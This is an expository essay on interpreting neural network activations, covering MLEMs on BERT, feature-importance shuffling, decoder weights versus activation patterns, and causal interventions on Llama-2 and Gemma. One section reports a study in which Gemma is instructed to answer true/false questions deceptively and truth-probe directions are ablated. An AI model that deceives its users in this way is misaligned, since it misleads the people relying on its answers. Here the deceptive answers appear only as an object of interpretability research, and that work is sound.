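W has to be *positive semidefinite*, which means that ΔᵀWΔ, like a squared distance, can't be negative for any Δ. Each diagonal entry of W is the weight of a single feature, and each off-diagonal entry is the weight of an interaction between two features. If the interactions are all zero, the predicted squared distance is the sum of the weights of the features on which the two inputs differ. Fitting W is then a ridge regression with non-negative weights and one row per pair of inputs. Jalouzot and colleagues used this diagonal form for all their results.

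Take three sentences, "I play", "I played" and "We played", and two features, tense and number. Suppose the squared distances are 4, 8 and 1:

| Pair | Tense differs | Number differs | D² | Best diagonal prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I play / I played | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| I play / We played | 1 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| I played / We played | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The diagonal model predicts the middle distance as the sum of the other two. Without a penalty, the least-squares weights are 5 for tense and 2 for number, and each prediction is off by 1. Adding an interaction makes the fit exact, with weights of 4 for tense, 1 for number and 1.5 for each of the two interaction entries, because 4 + 1 + 2 × 1.5 = 8. With those tense and number weights, the positive semidefinite condition keeps the interaction entry between −2 and 2, so the middle prediction must be between 1 and 9. The triangle inequality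 gives the same limits, because if the other two unsquared distances are 2 and 1, the third must be between 1 and 3.

In the running example, 400 sentences form 79,800 pairs. Two sentences with the same tense have an expected squared distance of 1,536, all of it noise, and two with different tenses have 1,543.68. The tense weight is the difference, 7.68, which equals the squared distance between the average activations for the two tenses. The squared distance for a single pair has a standard deviation of about 78, but the fitted weight varies by chance with a standard deviation of only 0.39. The weight is therefore almost 20 standard deviations above chance, as was the result when the researcher summed the squared t values of all 768 units. The two results agree because both calculations measure the distance between the two average activation vectors.

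Feature B affects no unit, but it gets a weight of 4.9 when it is the only feature in the model. Adding tense to the model reduces B's expected weight to zero. An MLEM can therefore test the null hypothesis that a distributed feature makes no contribution.

This works only if the regression includes a constant for the distance between sentences that share every listed feature. The published formula has no constant, although standard ridge software usually adds one. Without the constant, the feature weights would have to account for the 1,536, and they would be 852 for tense and 844 for B.

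### Shuffling correlated features

A positive weight is weak evidence that a feature contributes. Weights can't be negative, so sampling error gives an irrelevant feature a positive weight about half the time and a weight of zero otherwise. Jalouzot and colleagues therefore measure *feature importance*, the drop in the fitted model's performance when they shuffle one feature's values. *Targeted Learning for Variable Importance* (2024) expresses it as the loss with the shuffled feature minus the loss with the real one, summed over the test cases.

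How the researcher shuffles a feature matters when features are correlated. A plain shuffle of B breaks both its link to the activations and its link to tense, so "yesterday" disagrees with the tense in half of the sentences instead of a tenth. *Targeted Learning for Variable Importance* cites the common criticism that plain shuffling tests the model on combinations of features far from any in the data. *Conditional permutation* keeps the feature's link to the other features. Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023) do this in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* by keeping the part of a feature that depends on the others and shuffling only the independent part. For B, a researcher can shuffle the values within each tense.

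Suppose a ridge penalty has lowered the weight of tense from 7.68 to 5.9 and moved some of it to B, which gets 0.95. These are the importances, measured as the rise in mean squared error:

| | Plain shuffle | Conditional shuffle |
|---|---|---|
| Tense (A) | 20.8 | 13.4 |
| "Yesterday" (B) | 0.55 | 0 |

The plain shuffle gives B a small positive importance, which would become significant with enough data. The conditional shuffle gives it zero, because the shuffled copies of B predict tense exactly as well as the real B. Tense also loses some importance under the conditional shuffle, because B still partly reveals it. *Targeted Learning for Variable Importance* notes that conditional permutation estimates the same quantity as removing a feature and refitting the model, as the Encoding Probe does.

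The first version of the MLEM paper, from February 2024, measured feature importance with the conditional test of Chamma and colleagues. A 2025 conference abstract by Jalouzot and colleagues instead describes a plain shuffle, with importance measured as the drop in rank correlation between predicted and measured distances on held-out data. The importances in the abstract are therefore less protected against correlated features.

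### Sentence structure in BERT

Jalouzot and colleagues wrote grammars that generated four sets of sentences, each with labels for every feature:

| Dataset | Sentences | Features | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short sentences | 522 | 9 | "Which princess sang?" |
| Relative clauses | 7,680 | 14 | "The woman who sees the princess admires the actress." |
| Long-range agreement | 7,680 | 14 | "The woman near the princesses sees the actress." |
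| Large | 3,120 | 25 | "Everyone sees himself." |

The large set covers the most grammatical phenomena, but it has fewer sentences than the relative-clause and agreement sets because it uses a smaller vocabulary. The conference abstract represents each sentence by BERT's activations at a special marker that the model adds to the input, which gives 768 numbers per layer.

The most striking result was for *attachment site*, the place where a relative clause joins the main sentence. The clause can interrupt the main clause, as in "The woman who sees the princess admires the actress", or follow it, as in "The woman sees the princess who the actress admires". Attachment site had negligible importance in BERT's early layers, but its importance rose more than a thousandfold at layer 5 and peaked in the middle layers, whereas subject number was important throughout. A linear decoder could not show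 this difference because it decoded all the top features almost perfectly from every layer.

Jalouzot and colleagues infer that BERT carries out complex computations on attachment in the middle layers. The thousandfold rise in importance there is evidence that attachment site becomes a larger part of the geometry, but the size of the rise is easy to overestimate. For a feature with a small share of the geometry, importance grows with the square of the weight, and the weight is a squared distance. If nothing else in the layer changed, the distance between the average activations for the two attachment sites would need to grow only 5.6-fold to produce this rise. Importance also started close to zero, so a small absolute increase makes a large ratio.

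It is also unclear whether the rise reflects attachment itself. In the examples above, "who" is the third word when the clause interrupts and the sixth when it follows. The same is true of the other two sentence types in the design, which crosses attachment site with the role of "who" in its clause. The position of "who" therefore separates the sentences exactly as attachment site does, so no choice of weights can distinguish them. The late rise counts somewhat against word position as the explanation, because a surface property might be expected to matter from the first layers on. Sentences with an extra phrase before the clause would be a better test, because they would move "who" without changing the attachment.

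In layer 7, the sentences also formed nested clusters on a two-dimensional map of their distances, separating first by subject number, then by attachment site, and then by verb. Jalouzot and colleagues describe this as a hierarchical organisation that follows the order of the feature importances. Unequal weights alone can produce this nesting. Suppose number has a weight of 9, attachment site has a weight of 1, and they don't interact. The four combinations then lie at the corners of a rectangle with sides of 3 and 1, which looks like two distant pairs. The map is a useful check on the fit, but it doesn't show that the representation of attachment depends on number, or that BERT processes number first.

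As controls, Jalouzot and colleagues ran the analysis on an untrained BERT and on 25 copies trained from different random weights. The 25 copies show how much a profile depends on the particular training run, but any confound in the sentences would affect all of them.

### Single units against whole layers

MLEMs can also model one unit at a time, using the distance between two sentences in that unit alone. Jalouzot and colleagues used the short sentences to fit such a model to each of the 9,216 units across all layers, then compared these fits with those for many units together.

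In every layer, the joint models explained more of the variation in distances than the single-unit models did. From layer 4 on, the typical unit's fit got worse, while a growing number of outlying units came close to the joint fit. Jalouzot and colleagues interpret this as a mix of distributed information and information that single units carry. They also ranked the units of each layer by their separate fits and added them to the joint model one at a time. The fit peaked at between 10 and 100 units.

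Neither comparison is good evidence of a distributed code. The joint model with the best number of units always does at least as well as the best single unit, because a model with only the top-ranked unit is one of the candidates. Pooling also improves the fit even if every unit carries the feature strongly on its own. Suppose 100 units each respond to tense with an effect of 1 and independent noise of variance 1. A decoder could read the tense from any one of these units with 84% accuracy. But tense explains only 14% of the variation in one unit's squared distances, compared with 94% for all 100 together, because the noise averages out. Davis and colleagues made a related point about inferring multidimensional codes from a gap between multivariate and univariate results.

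The single-unit models gave a more specific finding. Jalouzot and colleagues grouped the units of layer 5 by their importance profiles and found that most groups had one dominant feature, with an importance about ten times that of any other. The conference abstract reports six groups:

| Main feature of the group | Units with that main feature | Units in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Question or statement | 258 | 258 |
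| Tense | 130 | 136 |
| Subject type | 99 | 127 |
| Verb frequency | 71 | 126 |
| Subject animacy | 95 | 101 |
| Subject gender | 11 | 20 |

Of the 768 units, 664 shared the main feature of their group. Jalouzot and colleagues call this spontaneous *disentanglement* because BERT's training did not explicitly require separate units.

The two accounts disagree about the other layers. The first version found one or two fewer feature groups in each earlier layer. In layers 6 to 12 it found only a group for questions and a catch-all group, and concluded that later layers show no disentanglement for these features. The conference abstract states that every layer has distinct specialised groups, but gives details only for layer 5. The two versions also shuffled differently and used different numbers of groups, either of which might explain some of the disagreement.

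Importance profiles also make units look more selective than they are. In a single-unit model, importance grows with the fourth power of the unit's response, so a unit that responds 1.8 times as strongly to tense as to number would give tense about ten times the importance. The first version divided each unit's profile by the quality of its fit, so a unit that barely carries any feature could look as specialised as one that carries a single feature strongly. With enough sentences, all 768 units of the running example would count as selective for tense, although tense explains only 0.25% of the variance in each. Finding units that are selective in this sense therefore doesn't show that only a few units carry the feature.

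Another reason to check this result is that the axes of BERT's residual stream have no special role in its design. Rotating them would leave the joint MLEM unchanged but would change every single-unit model. If the groups disappeared after random rotations, the clustering would be evidence that training had aligned these features with BERT's own axes. If similar groups also appeared on the rotated axes, we could conclude little from them about individual units.

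### Testing the claim of fewer false positives

Jalouzot and colleagues claim that MLEMs are more robust to type-I errors than decoding because an MLEM includes many features at once, along with simple confounds such as sentence length, and estimates what each contributes. The running example supports this claim, since B's expected weight is zero once the MLEM includes tense.

That protection comes from including tense, though, not from modelling distances. An encoding model with both features offers the same protection, as does a conditional probe that controls for tense. The claim holds for the usual way of decoding, with one feature at a time and no controls, but not for decoding in general.

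The BERT experiments are a weak test of it. The first version doesn't measure how often either method reports a feature that is known to contribute nothing. The conference abstract presents the decoders' near-perfect scores in every layer as an illustration of the false-positive risk, but these may be true positives if the whole sentence is recoverable from the activations. The design of the sentences makes this more likely. For example, attachment site varies independently of the role of "who" in its clause, so a decoder couldn't score near-perfectly on one by detecting the other.

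A fair test would need features that are known to contribute nothing but are correlated with features that do. Three such cases show where an MLEM would fail:

| Situation | Weight of the real feature | Weight of the irrelevant one |
|---|---|---|
| Tense is missing from the list | – | 4.9 |
| A tagger gets 5.3% of the tense labels wrong | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Sentence length counts only as "same" or "different" | 1.71 | 0.68 |

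The first two cases are the familiar problems of omitted and mislabelled confounds, with B as the irrelevant feature. With the tagger's labels, B's weight is about half that of tense. In the Encoding Probe, the same labelling errors made B look about a quarter as important as tense.

The third problem comes from the difference vectors. In the earlier example, subordinate clauses occur in 90% of long sentences and 10% of short and medium ones, but have no effect on the activations. If the activations move one step along a line for each step in length, the squared distance is 4 between a short and a long sentence and 1 between neighbouring lengths. The published definition of Δ enters a 1 in both cases. Sentences that differ in clauses are more likely to differ greatly in length, so the regression gives clauses a weight of 0.68. Replacing the 1 with the squared difference in length reduces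 this weight to zero. The short sentences also have graded features, such as the frequency of the verb, so it matters how the researcher codes these features.

Jalouzot and colleagues revised the paper in November 2025 and added simulations in which the true importances are known. Such simulations can show whether a method ranks the contributing features correctly. To settle the claim about type-I errors, the simulations would also need correlated features with a true importance of exactly zero, and a count of how often each method reports them as important.

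### Dependent pairs

The 7,680 sentences about relative clauses form more than 29 million pairs, but each sentence belongs to 7,679 of them. A sentence with unusual activations is far from almost every other sentence, so the pairs are not independent observations.

The effect on a significance test depends on how common the feature is. Suppose the feature is unrelated to the activations of 400 sentences, and an ordinary regression test treats the 79,800 pairs as independent. If half of the sentences have the feature, each sentence is in about as many pairs that differ on the feature as pairs that share it. The effects of unusual sentences then cancel out, and a test at the 5% level has a false-positive rate of only about 0.6%. If 40 of the 400 sentences have the feature, each of those 40 is in 360 pairs that differ on it and only 39 that don't. A few unusual sentences among the 40 can therefore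 shift the feature's weight considerably, and the false-positive rate is about 82%.

Researchers can fix this by treating sentences, not pairs, as the unit of analysis. They shuffle a feature's values among sentences before recomputing the differences, and exclude every pair that involves a test sentence from the training data. In a paper on statistical inference for representational geometries, Schütt and colleagues use a bootstrap that resamples both participants and stimuli, so that conclusions can extend to new people and new stimuli. They checked it in simulations with deep networks, where the true model is known. When sentences come from a template, treating them as the unit may still overstate the evidence, because thousands of sentences can share a few nouns and verbs. A claim about sentences with other words requires resampling or holding out the words.

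### The choice of distance

Distances add up the variation in every direction, so an MLEM, like the Encoding Probe, can give a feature almost no importance even though it is easy to decode. Tense explains only 0.24% of the variation in squared distances in the running example, and less than a millionth in the two-unit case where one unit cancels the noise in the other. Attachment site in the early layers of BERT may well be another feature that is easy to decode but has little effect on distances.

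Units with a large variance have the opposite effect, and squaring makes this effect stronger than in the Encoding Probe. A single unit with a standard deviation of 10, which supplied 12% of the layer's variance in the earlier example, would supply 93% of the variation in squared distances. Any feature that affected that unit would dominate the results.

A researcher can change this by choosing another distance. Rescaling every unit to the same variance would stop a single unit from dominating. The Mahalanobis distance, which rescales every *direction* according to its noise, would also bring out the tense signal in the two-unit case. But it would magnify directions along which activations barely vary, so a large weight would no longer mean that the feature accounts for much of the layer's activity. Cosine distance depends only on the angle between two activation vectors, so it can't detect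 a feature that makes the vectors longer without turning them. These measures are all reasonable, but they can rank the same features differently. Repeating the analysis with two or three of them would show which rankings depend on the choice.

### Comparing BERT, GPT-2 and Mamba

Feature importances cover the same features for every network, so researchers can use MLEMs to compare networks whose units do not correspond. Salle and colleagues did this with BERT, GPT-2 and Mamba. The first two are transformers, and Mamba is a *state-space model*, which updates an internal state as it processes a text. They analysed the activations for individual words, using features such as part of speech, tense, number, word length and position in the sentence.

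Part of speech was the most important feature throughout the two transformers, but only in the first and last layers of Mamba. In Mamba, the importance of word position rose sharply around layer 10. Grammatical number tended to become less important from early to later layers in all three networks.

Salle and colleagues then measured the similarity of two layers by how well their importance rankings agreed, weighting the top ranks more heavily. Layer 8 of GPT-2 and layer 4 of BERT were the most alike, at 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement. Layer 8 of Mamba and layer 4 of BERT were the least alike, at −0.24. Across all pairs of layers, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.69 with ordinary RSA. RSA gives only the overall similarity, while the profiles also suggest a reason for it. In Mamba, the early and late layers formed two separate blocks, and the jump in word position explains where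 they divide.

The explanations can only involve the listed features, which Salle and colleagues chose by hand, without interactions. They also used a plain shuffle, so correlations between features could affect the profiles. They checked for such correlations, which are hard to avoid with words. A sentence that starts with "the", for example, links a word's position to its part of speech and length. Some features also don't apply to every word. "The" has neither tense nor gender, and if the coding counts "the" and "sang" as differing in tense, the tense column partly records a difference in part of speech. The contrast between Mamba and the transformers would be more convincing if it persisted under conditional permutation and when only words of the same category were compared.

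## From a fitted model to the units and directions the network uses

A probe or an encoding model can show that a layer carries information about tense. Large decoding weights or encoding coefficients are not reliable evidence of which units or directions the rest of the network uses, though many researchers treat them that way. An example with two units is enough to show why they are unreliable.

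### A unit that cancels noise

Take the earlier pair of units that share the same noise, but with a stronger tense signal in unit 1:

x₁ = A + e  
x₂ = e

As before, e has a variance of 1. The best linear decoder subtracts the second unit from the first, so its weights are 1 and −1. A researcher who judged importance by the size of the weights would conclude that both units carry tense equally, although unit 2 is independent of tense. If unit 2 were e/2, its weight would be −2, twice the size of unit 1's. A univariate encoding model avoids this error because its coefficient for tense is 1 in unit 1 and 0 in unit 2.

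Kriegeskorte and Douglas explain that a weight reflects what a predictor contributes alongside all the other predictors, which can be very different from what it predicts by itself. The size of the error from confusing the two depends on how much noise the units share. If both units have the same amount of noise, with correlation ρ, unit 2 gets −ρ times the weight of unit 1, so a correlation of 0.1 gives it a weight only a tenth the size, with the opposite sign.

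The opposite error also occurs. In Cox and Rogers's simulation, the LASSO classifier gave most of the informative units a weight of zero. Because of both errors, Kriegeskorte and Douglas suggest interpreting a model's accuracy but not its weights.

Encoding coefficients avoid the noise-cancelling error, but they don't measure whether the network uses a unit either. Suppose two networks contain this pair of units. In the first, the next layer computes x₁ − x₂ and classifies the tense correctly every time. In the second, the next layer uses only x₁ and is right 84.1% of the time. The units have the same activations in both networks, so any decoder or encoding model fitted to them gives the same result. But setting unit 2 to zero would reduce the first network's accuracy to 84.1% and have no effect on the second. A researcher who took unit 2's encoding coefficient of zero as evidence that the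 network doesn't use it would be wrong about the first network, even though the coefficient is correct.

### Turning weights into activation patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2014), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, gave a formula for converting a linear decoder into an encoding model. Their concern was with researchers who need to know where a process takes place, such as a surgeon deciding which brain tissue to remove. For a decoder with weights w and output ŷ = wᵀx, the *activation pattern* is:

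a = Σw / var(ŷ)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the units. Each entry of a is the covariance of one unit with the decoder's output, divided by the variance of that output, which is the slope from regressing the unit on the output. With several features, W has one column of weights per feature, and the patterns are the columns of ΣW(WᵀΣW)⁻¹.

In the two-unit example, unit 1 has a variance of 2, unit 2 has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. Multiplying the covariance matrix by the weights (1, −1) gives 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1 for unit 1 and 1 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 0 for unit 2. The decoder's output is A, which has a variance of 1, so the pattern is (1, 0) and unit 2 is no longer a false positive.

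For an unpenalised least-squares decoder, Σw is the covariance of each unit with the feature. The pattern is therefore proportional to the univariate encoding coefficients and has the same faults. In the running example, the pattern for "yesterday" (B) has a non-zero entry for all 768 units because the conversion doesn't control for tense.

The formula describes the activity that goes with the decoder's output. Interpreting it as the activity that goes with the feature assumes that the output follows only the feature. A ridge penalty can break this assumption. With λ/n = 1, the weights in the two-unit example become 0.4 and −0.2, and the output becomes 0.4A + 0.2e. The pattern is now (3, 1), so unit 2 appears to respond a third as strongly as unit 1, because the output still contains some of unit 2's noise. A researcher who has the labels can avoid this by computing each unit's covariance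 with the true feature instead.

The conversion also assumes that testing for linear relationships is enough to detect dependence. Weichwald and colleagues point out that a linear model tests only for correlation, and that a lack of correlation generally implies independence only if the variables are jointly Gaussian. Tense has only two values, so it can't be jointly Gaussian with the activations. An entry of zero means that the unit has the same average activation for both tenses, but its activation could still vary more for one tense than the other.

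### What encoding and decoding can establish together

Weichwald and colleagues worked out when the relevance of a unit supports a causal conclusion. They define two tests:

- A unit is relevant in *encoding* if it depends on the experimental condition when considered alone.
- A unit is relevant in *decoding* if it still depends on the condition once all the other units are known. One common test shuffles the unit's values and checks whether decoding accuracy falls.

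The conclusions depend on whether the condition comes before the activity, as a stimulus does, or after it, as a response does:

| Encoding | Decoding | Condition is a stimulus | Condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Not tested | The unit is an effect | Inconclusive |
| Irrelevant | Not tested | Not an effect | Not a cause |
| Not tested | Either result | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
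| Relevant | Relevant | An effect, direct or indirect | Inconclusive |
| Relevant | Irrelevant | An indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| Irrelevant | Relevant | Not an effect, but provides context | Not a cause, but provides context |
| Irrelevant | Irrelevant | Neither | Neither |

Decoding alone can't establish which units tense affects, because a decoder may use a unit that tense doesn't affect and ignore one that it does. Unit 2 in the noise-cancelling example is relevant in decoding, though tense doesn't affect it. Weichwald and colleagues say that such a unit "provides brain state context", because it helps the decoder remove variation in unit 1 that is unrelated to the stimulus. If unit 2 were instead a noisy copy of unit 1, tense would affect it, but a decoder that already had unit 1 would gain nothing from it.

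The encoding rule for stimuli applies only when the experimenter assigns the stimulus at random. In collected text, "yesterday" tends to occur with the past tense, which makes it relevant in encoding, and the rule would wrongly classify all 768 units of the running example as effects of the word.

An experiment with electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity from the scalp, shows how the two tests can work together. Weichwald and colleagues analysed recordings from 17 men told either to rest or to plan a reaching movement, and measured the strength of one brain rhythm in six sources. All six were relevant in encoding, so the instruction affected all of them, but this didn't show which effects were direct. Only two, in sensorimotor and visual areas, were also relevant in decoding. They concluded that the instruction directly affected at least one of these two, and affected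 the other four only through sources they had measured.

This conclusion depends on accepting a null hypothesis. The group p-values for the four "irrelevant" sources ranged from 0.13 to 0.79, and Weichwald and colleagues treated anything above 0.10 as evidence of irrelevance. With more data, a decoding test might have found a contribution from the source with the lowest p-value. "Direct" is relative to the six measured sources, because an unmeasured area could lie in between.

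The combination doesn't help when a unit is relevant in both tests. Let h be some other property of the input and compare two networks:

- In the first, x₁ = A + h and x₂ = x₁ + h, so unit 2 receives tense only through unit 1.
- In the second, x₁ = A + h and x₂ = A + 2h, so unit 2 receives tense directly.

The two networks produce identical activations. In both, unit 2 varies with tense, and including it improves decoding because 2x₁ − x₂ = A. No analysis of the activations alone could determine whether the effect on unit 2 is direct.

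To find out what a network *uses*, the researcher has to treat its output as the condition, and the column for responses supports mainly negative conclusions. Even these can be wrong for a neural network. In the network that computes x₁ − x₂, setting unit 2 to zero makes the network give the wrong tense in 15.9% of sentences, so unit 2 is a cause of the output. The rules imply that it isn't, because the noise it carries cancels exactly, which makes the unit independent of the output.

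The rules assume *faithfulness*, which rules out independence that arises because two effects happen to cancel. Weichwald and colleagues argue that such cancellation is unlikely unless something in nature favours it. Training a network does favour it, because cancelling noise improves the network's predictions.

The decoding test has another problem in deterministic networks. If any 767 of a layer's 768 units are enough to identify the sentence, an ideal decoder gains nothing from the remaining unit. Every unit would then be irrelevant in decoding, and the test would classify every unit that responds to tense as an indirect effect, even if the network computes them all in parallel. Real decoders are less capable, so some units would still pass, but the result would reflect the decoder's limits as much as the network's causal structure.

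### Removing what a probe reads

Interventions test the no-use null directly. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Giulianelli and colleagues first showed in 2018 that a trained probe could steer a model's behaviour. Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed a way to remove the information a probe reads, and Elazar and colleagues (2021) measured what this removal did to the model's behaviour, a method they called *amnesic probing*. For a probe with weights w, it replaces the activation vector x with:

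x̃ = x − (wᵀx / wᵀw) · w

The new vector, x̃, has no component along w. If the model performs worse with x̃ than with x, it probably used something along w. According to *Decodability is Not Causality*, Elazar and colleagues found that a property's probing accuracy need not correlate with its importance for the model's task.

Removing one direction often leaves some of the feature behind. In the two-unit example, w is (1, −1), and after the removal both units equal A/2 + e. A new decoder can still read tense from either unit with 69.1% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore train a new probe on what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until the probes fail. In the example, the second removal sets both units to zero, which erases e along with tense. If e represented sentence length and the network needed it, performance would fall for a reason unrelated to tense.

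In this case, subtracting the decoder's output, A, along the activation pattern (1, 0) removes tense more cleanly than subtracting it along the weights. It leaves both units equal to e, which removes tense exactly and preserves everything else. The removal is exact because the decoder reads tense without error, which real decoders rarely do.

An intervention can also give a false positive for a correlated feature. Suppose the next layer in the running example reads tense from the 768 units and is right 91.7% of the time. A researcher interested in "yesterday" trains a probe for B, removes its direction, and sees the network's accuracy on tense fall to 50%. The ideal probes for tense and for B have the same direction, so the researcher has removed tense and would be wrong to conclude from the drop that the network relies on the word.

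Removing a random direction as a control wouldn't expose the mistake, because a random direction contains almost none of the tense signal. The network would remain about 91.7% accurate, and the effect attributed to B would look even more convincing. A better control is to remove the tense direction first, then test whether removing any information about B that a probe can still decode has a further effect. In the running example it wouldn't, because no information about B remains after the first removal.

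### How regularisation changes the direction

*Pretty Linear Liars* by Emneby and colleagues tests whether a probe's direction has the expected effect on the output, and how this depends on the ridge penalty. Their first test used a small transformer that Shai and colleagues (2024) had trained on sequences of three symbols generated by a process with three hidden states. To predict the next symbol as well as possible, the network has to track the probability of each hidden state. Both these probabilities and the correct prediction for any set of them can be computed exactly, so the researchers knew what output a successful intervention should produce.

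Their second test used the language model Llama-2-7B and 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". The probe predicted the person's birth year from layer 8's 4,096 outputs at the last token of the name. The intervention was the two-person swap described in the first section. Its error is how far the predicted decade was from the decade of the person whose value the researchers copied.

They compared an unpenalised probe with ridge probes, and kept the penalty that gave the lowest error after intervention. For reference, they used Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which trains a direction by its effect on the output, without trying to decode the target. All errors are mean squared errors:

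| Network | Direction | Decoding error | Error after intervention | Variance along direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Unpenalised | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | – |
| Llama-2-7B | Unpenalised | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | – |

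In both networks, the probe that decoded best had almost no influence on the output. Llama's error without any intervention, 13.7, corresponds to a typical miss of 3.7 decades. The ridge direction reduced the miss to 2.7 decades, and DAS reduced it to 2.5. Even the DAS direction, which was trained to change the birth decade, achieved only part of the expected change.

The ridge formula from the first section explains the difference, because it adds λ/n to each principal component's variance in the denominator of the weight. The chosen penalty for Llama was 10,000, so λ/n was 1.25. This divides the weight on a component with variance 0.01 by 126, but reduces the weight on a component with variance 10 by only 11%. Without the penalty, the probe put most of its weight on components that hardly vary.

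The small transformer was an extreme case. One component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ had 91.5% of the squared weight. Variation this small looks like rounding error. A component's contribution to the prediction is its weight times its value, so even a huge weight on this component may contribute very little.

The unpenalised probe failed partly because swapping values along its direction barely changes the activations. In Llama, the standard deviation across people was about 2.0 along the ridge direction and 0.14 along the unpenalised one. The test therefore shows that natural differences along the unpenalised direction don't matter, but a larger change might have had some effect. To check whether the probe had combined several individually weak components into a useful direction, Emneby and colleagues let DAS search among the 100 components with the largest weights. It found no direction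 with a real effect, though these components held only 34.8% of the probe's squared weight.

Held-out data would have exposed the problem in Llama but not in the small transformer. With an 80/20 split, the unpenalised probe's error in Llama rose from 0.05 on its training data to 0.38 on new data, while the ridge probe's error hardly changed (0.27 to 0.28). In the small transformer, the unpenalised probe was about ten times as accurate as the ridge probe even on held-out sequences, but still had no effect on the output. Cross-validation, the usual way to choose the penalty, would therefore favour the wrong direction in that model. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty based on the results of interventions.

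In both networks, the error after intervention rose again when the regularisation penalty became too large. Ridge regression also doesn't simply pick the direction with the most variance. In Llama, the top principal component had about 6,700 times the variance of the chosen ridge direction, which put little weight on that component.

The noise-cancelling example shows why no fixed rule can work. The unpenalised direction there is (1, −1), and a very large penalty turns it towards (1, 0). Suppose a researcher swaps the component along each direction between two sentences of different tense:

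| Direction | Next layer reads x₁ − x₂ | Next layer reads x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| Unpenalised (1, −1) | Output changes fully | Output changes by half as much as it should |
| Large penalty (1, 0) | Output changes fully on average, with added noise | Output changes fully |

The unpenalised direction gives the better intervention if the network cancels the noise; otherwise the penalised direction does. The two networks have the same activations, so we can only tell which direction is right by intervening.

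The evidence so far comes from one small transformer and one task in one language model. Emneby and colleagues also studied only probes for continuous targets, whereas most probes predict categories. *Decodability is Not Causality* gives some reason to expect a similar sensitivity in probes that predict categories. It reports a logistic probe for deception whose training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100% across a range of penalties. But only about four of the 30 learned directions with the largest weights in the unpenalised probe remained in the top 30 under the strongest penalty.

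### Directions that a probe reads and directions that change the answer

The main experiment in *Decodability is Not Causality* splits a probe's direction into parts and tests each group of parts separately. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open language model, to answer "True" or "False" deceptively when given factual statements. They used a probe from Bürger and colleagues (2024) that distinguished true statements from false ones almost perfectly in layer 20 (AUROC 0.98). A sparse autoencoder supplied 16,384 learned directions for describing that layer's activations.

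They ranked these directions once by their alignment with the probe's weights and once by a gradient, which estimates how much a small change along the direction would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 directions appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. That is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the directions best aligned with the probe were not among those to which the answer was most sensitive.

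To test the directions, the researchers subtracted the contribution of 16 of them at a time and counted how many answers flipped. They also measured how much the probe's own output changed, relative to its original size:

| Directions removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
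| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The model still answered "True" or "False" in every case, so the flips don't reflect a general breakdown. The size of the change can't explain the ordering either. Removing the 16 most aligned directions took away 13.9% of the activation vector's length, against 5.7% for the 16 that ranked high on both lists, yet it flipped half as many answers. The gap was smaller on held-out statements, where directions high in both rankings flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for an equal number that ranked high only for the probe.

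Few of the autoencoder's directions are active on any one input, so removing 16 random ones usually has almost no effect. This makes the random control weaker than it looks. A fairer control would remove random directions that are as active as the tested ones.

The first row also limits the claim in the title. The researchers chose that group by how much each direction contributed to the probe's output, accounting for how active it was, without using the model's answers. Removing the group flipped almost as many answers as removing the probe's whole direction, which flipped 18.1%. The information that the probe reads does affect this model's answers, but using the weights alone failed to identify the important parts. This is the same mistake as interpreting a decoder's weights without considering how the units vary.

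It is less certain that these directions represent *truth*. In a test on 800 statements, removing the 16 directions that ranked high in both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way. The researchers attribute this to the loss of evidence for truth. But the model had answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so only 90 answers could flip the other way. The flip rates were 12.1% and 4.4%, which are much closer than the counts. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the removal didn't make the model honest. The directions might partly encode a tendency to answer "True" regardless of the statement.

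### False positives and misses from interventions

Even if the researcher has found the right direction, an intervention can create activations that never occur on real inputs. Emneby and colleagues cite a warning by Makelov and colleagues (2024) that such activations can engage pathways the network doesn't normally use. Suppose unit p equals tense but has no effect on the next layer, while unit q is zero for every real sentence but would affect the next layer if an intervention changed it. The network then doesn't use tense from either unit.

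Suppose the researcher tests the direction that weights p and q equally, and replaces the component along it in a present-tense sentence (A = −1) with the component from a past-tense sentence (A = +1). This raises both units by 1. Unit p goes from −1 to 0, which has no effect on the output. Unit q goes from 0 to 1, which shifts the output towards the past tense. The network therefore appears to use tense, but the output changed only because the intervention activated q, which is 0 on all real sentences.

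Emneby and colleagues reduced the risk of unnatural activations by copying only values that real prompts produce along the tested direction. The example also passes this check, because the copied component is natural even though the resulting combination of p and q is not. A method such as DAS, which searches for any direction that changes the output, could find the direction in the example, but a ridge probe would not, because q never varies and so gets zero weight. Success with ridge directions is therefore better evidence of real use than success with DAS.

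Interventions can also miss a feature that the network uses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that performance can stay the same after a removal even if the network used the information, because it may have another copy or another route to the same answer. Suppose the next layer adds two exact copies of the tense signal and outputs the sign of the sum. Removing either copy changes no answers, but removing both reduces accuracy to chance. Testing one copy at a time would therefore fail to reject the null hypothesis that the network doesn't use that copy.

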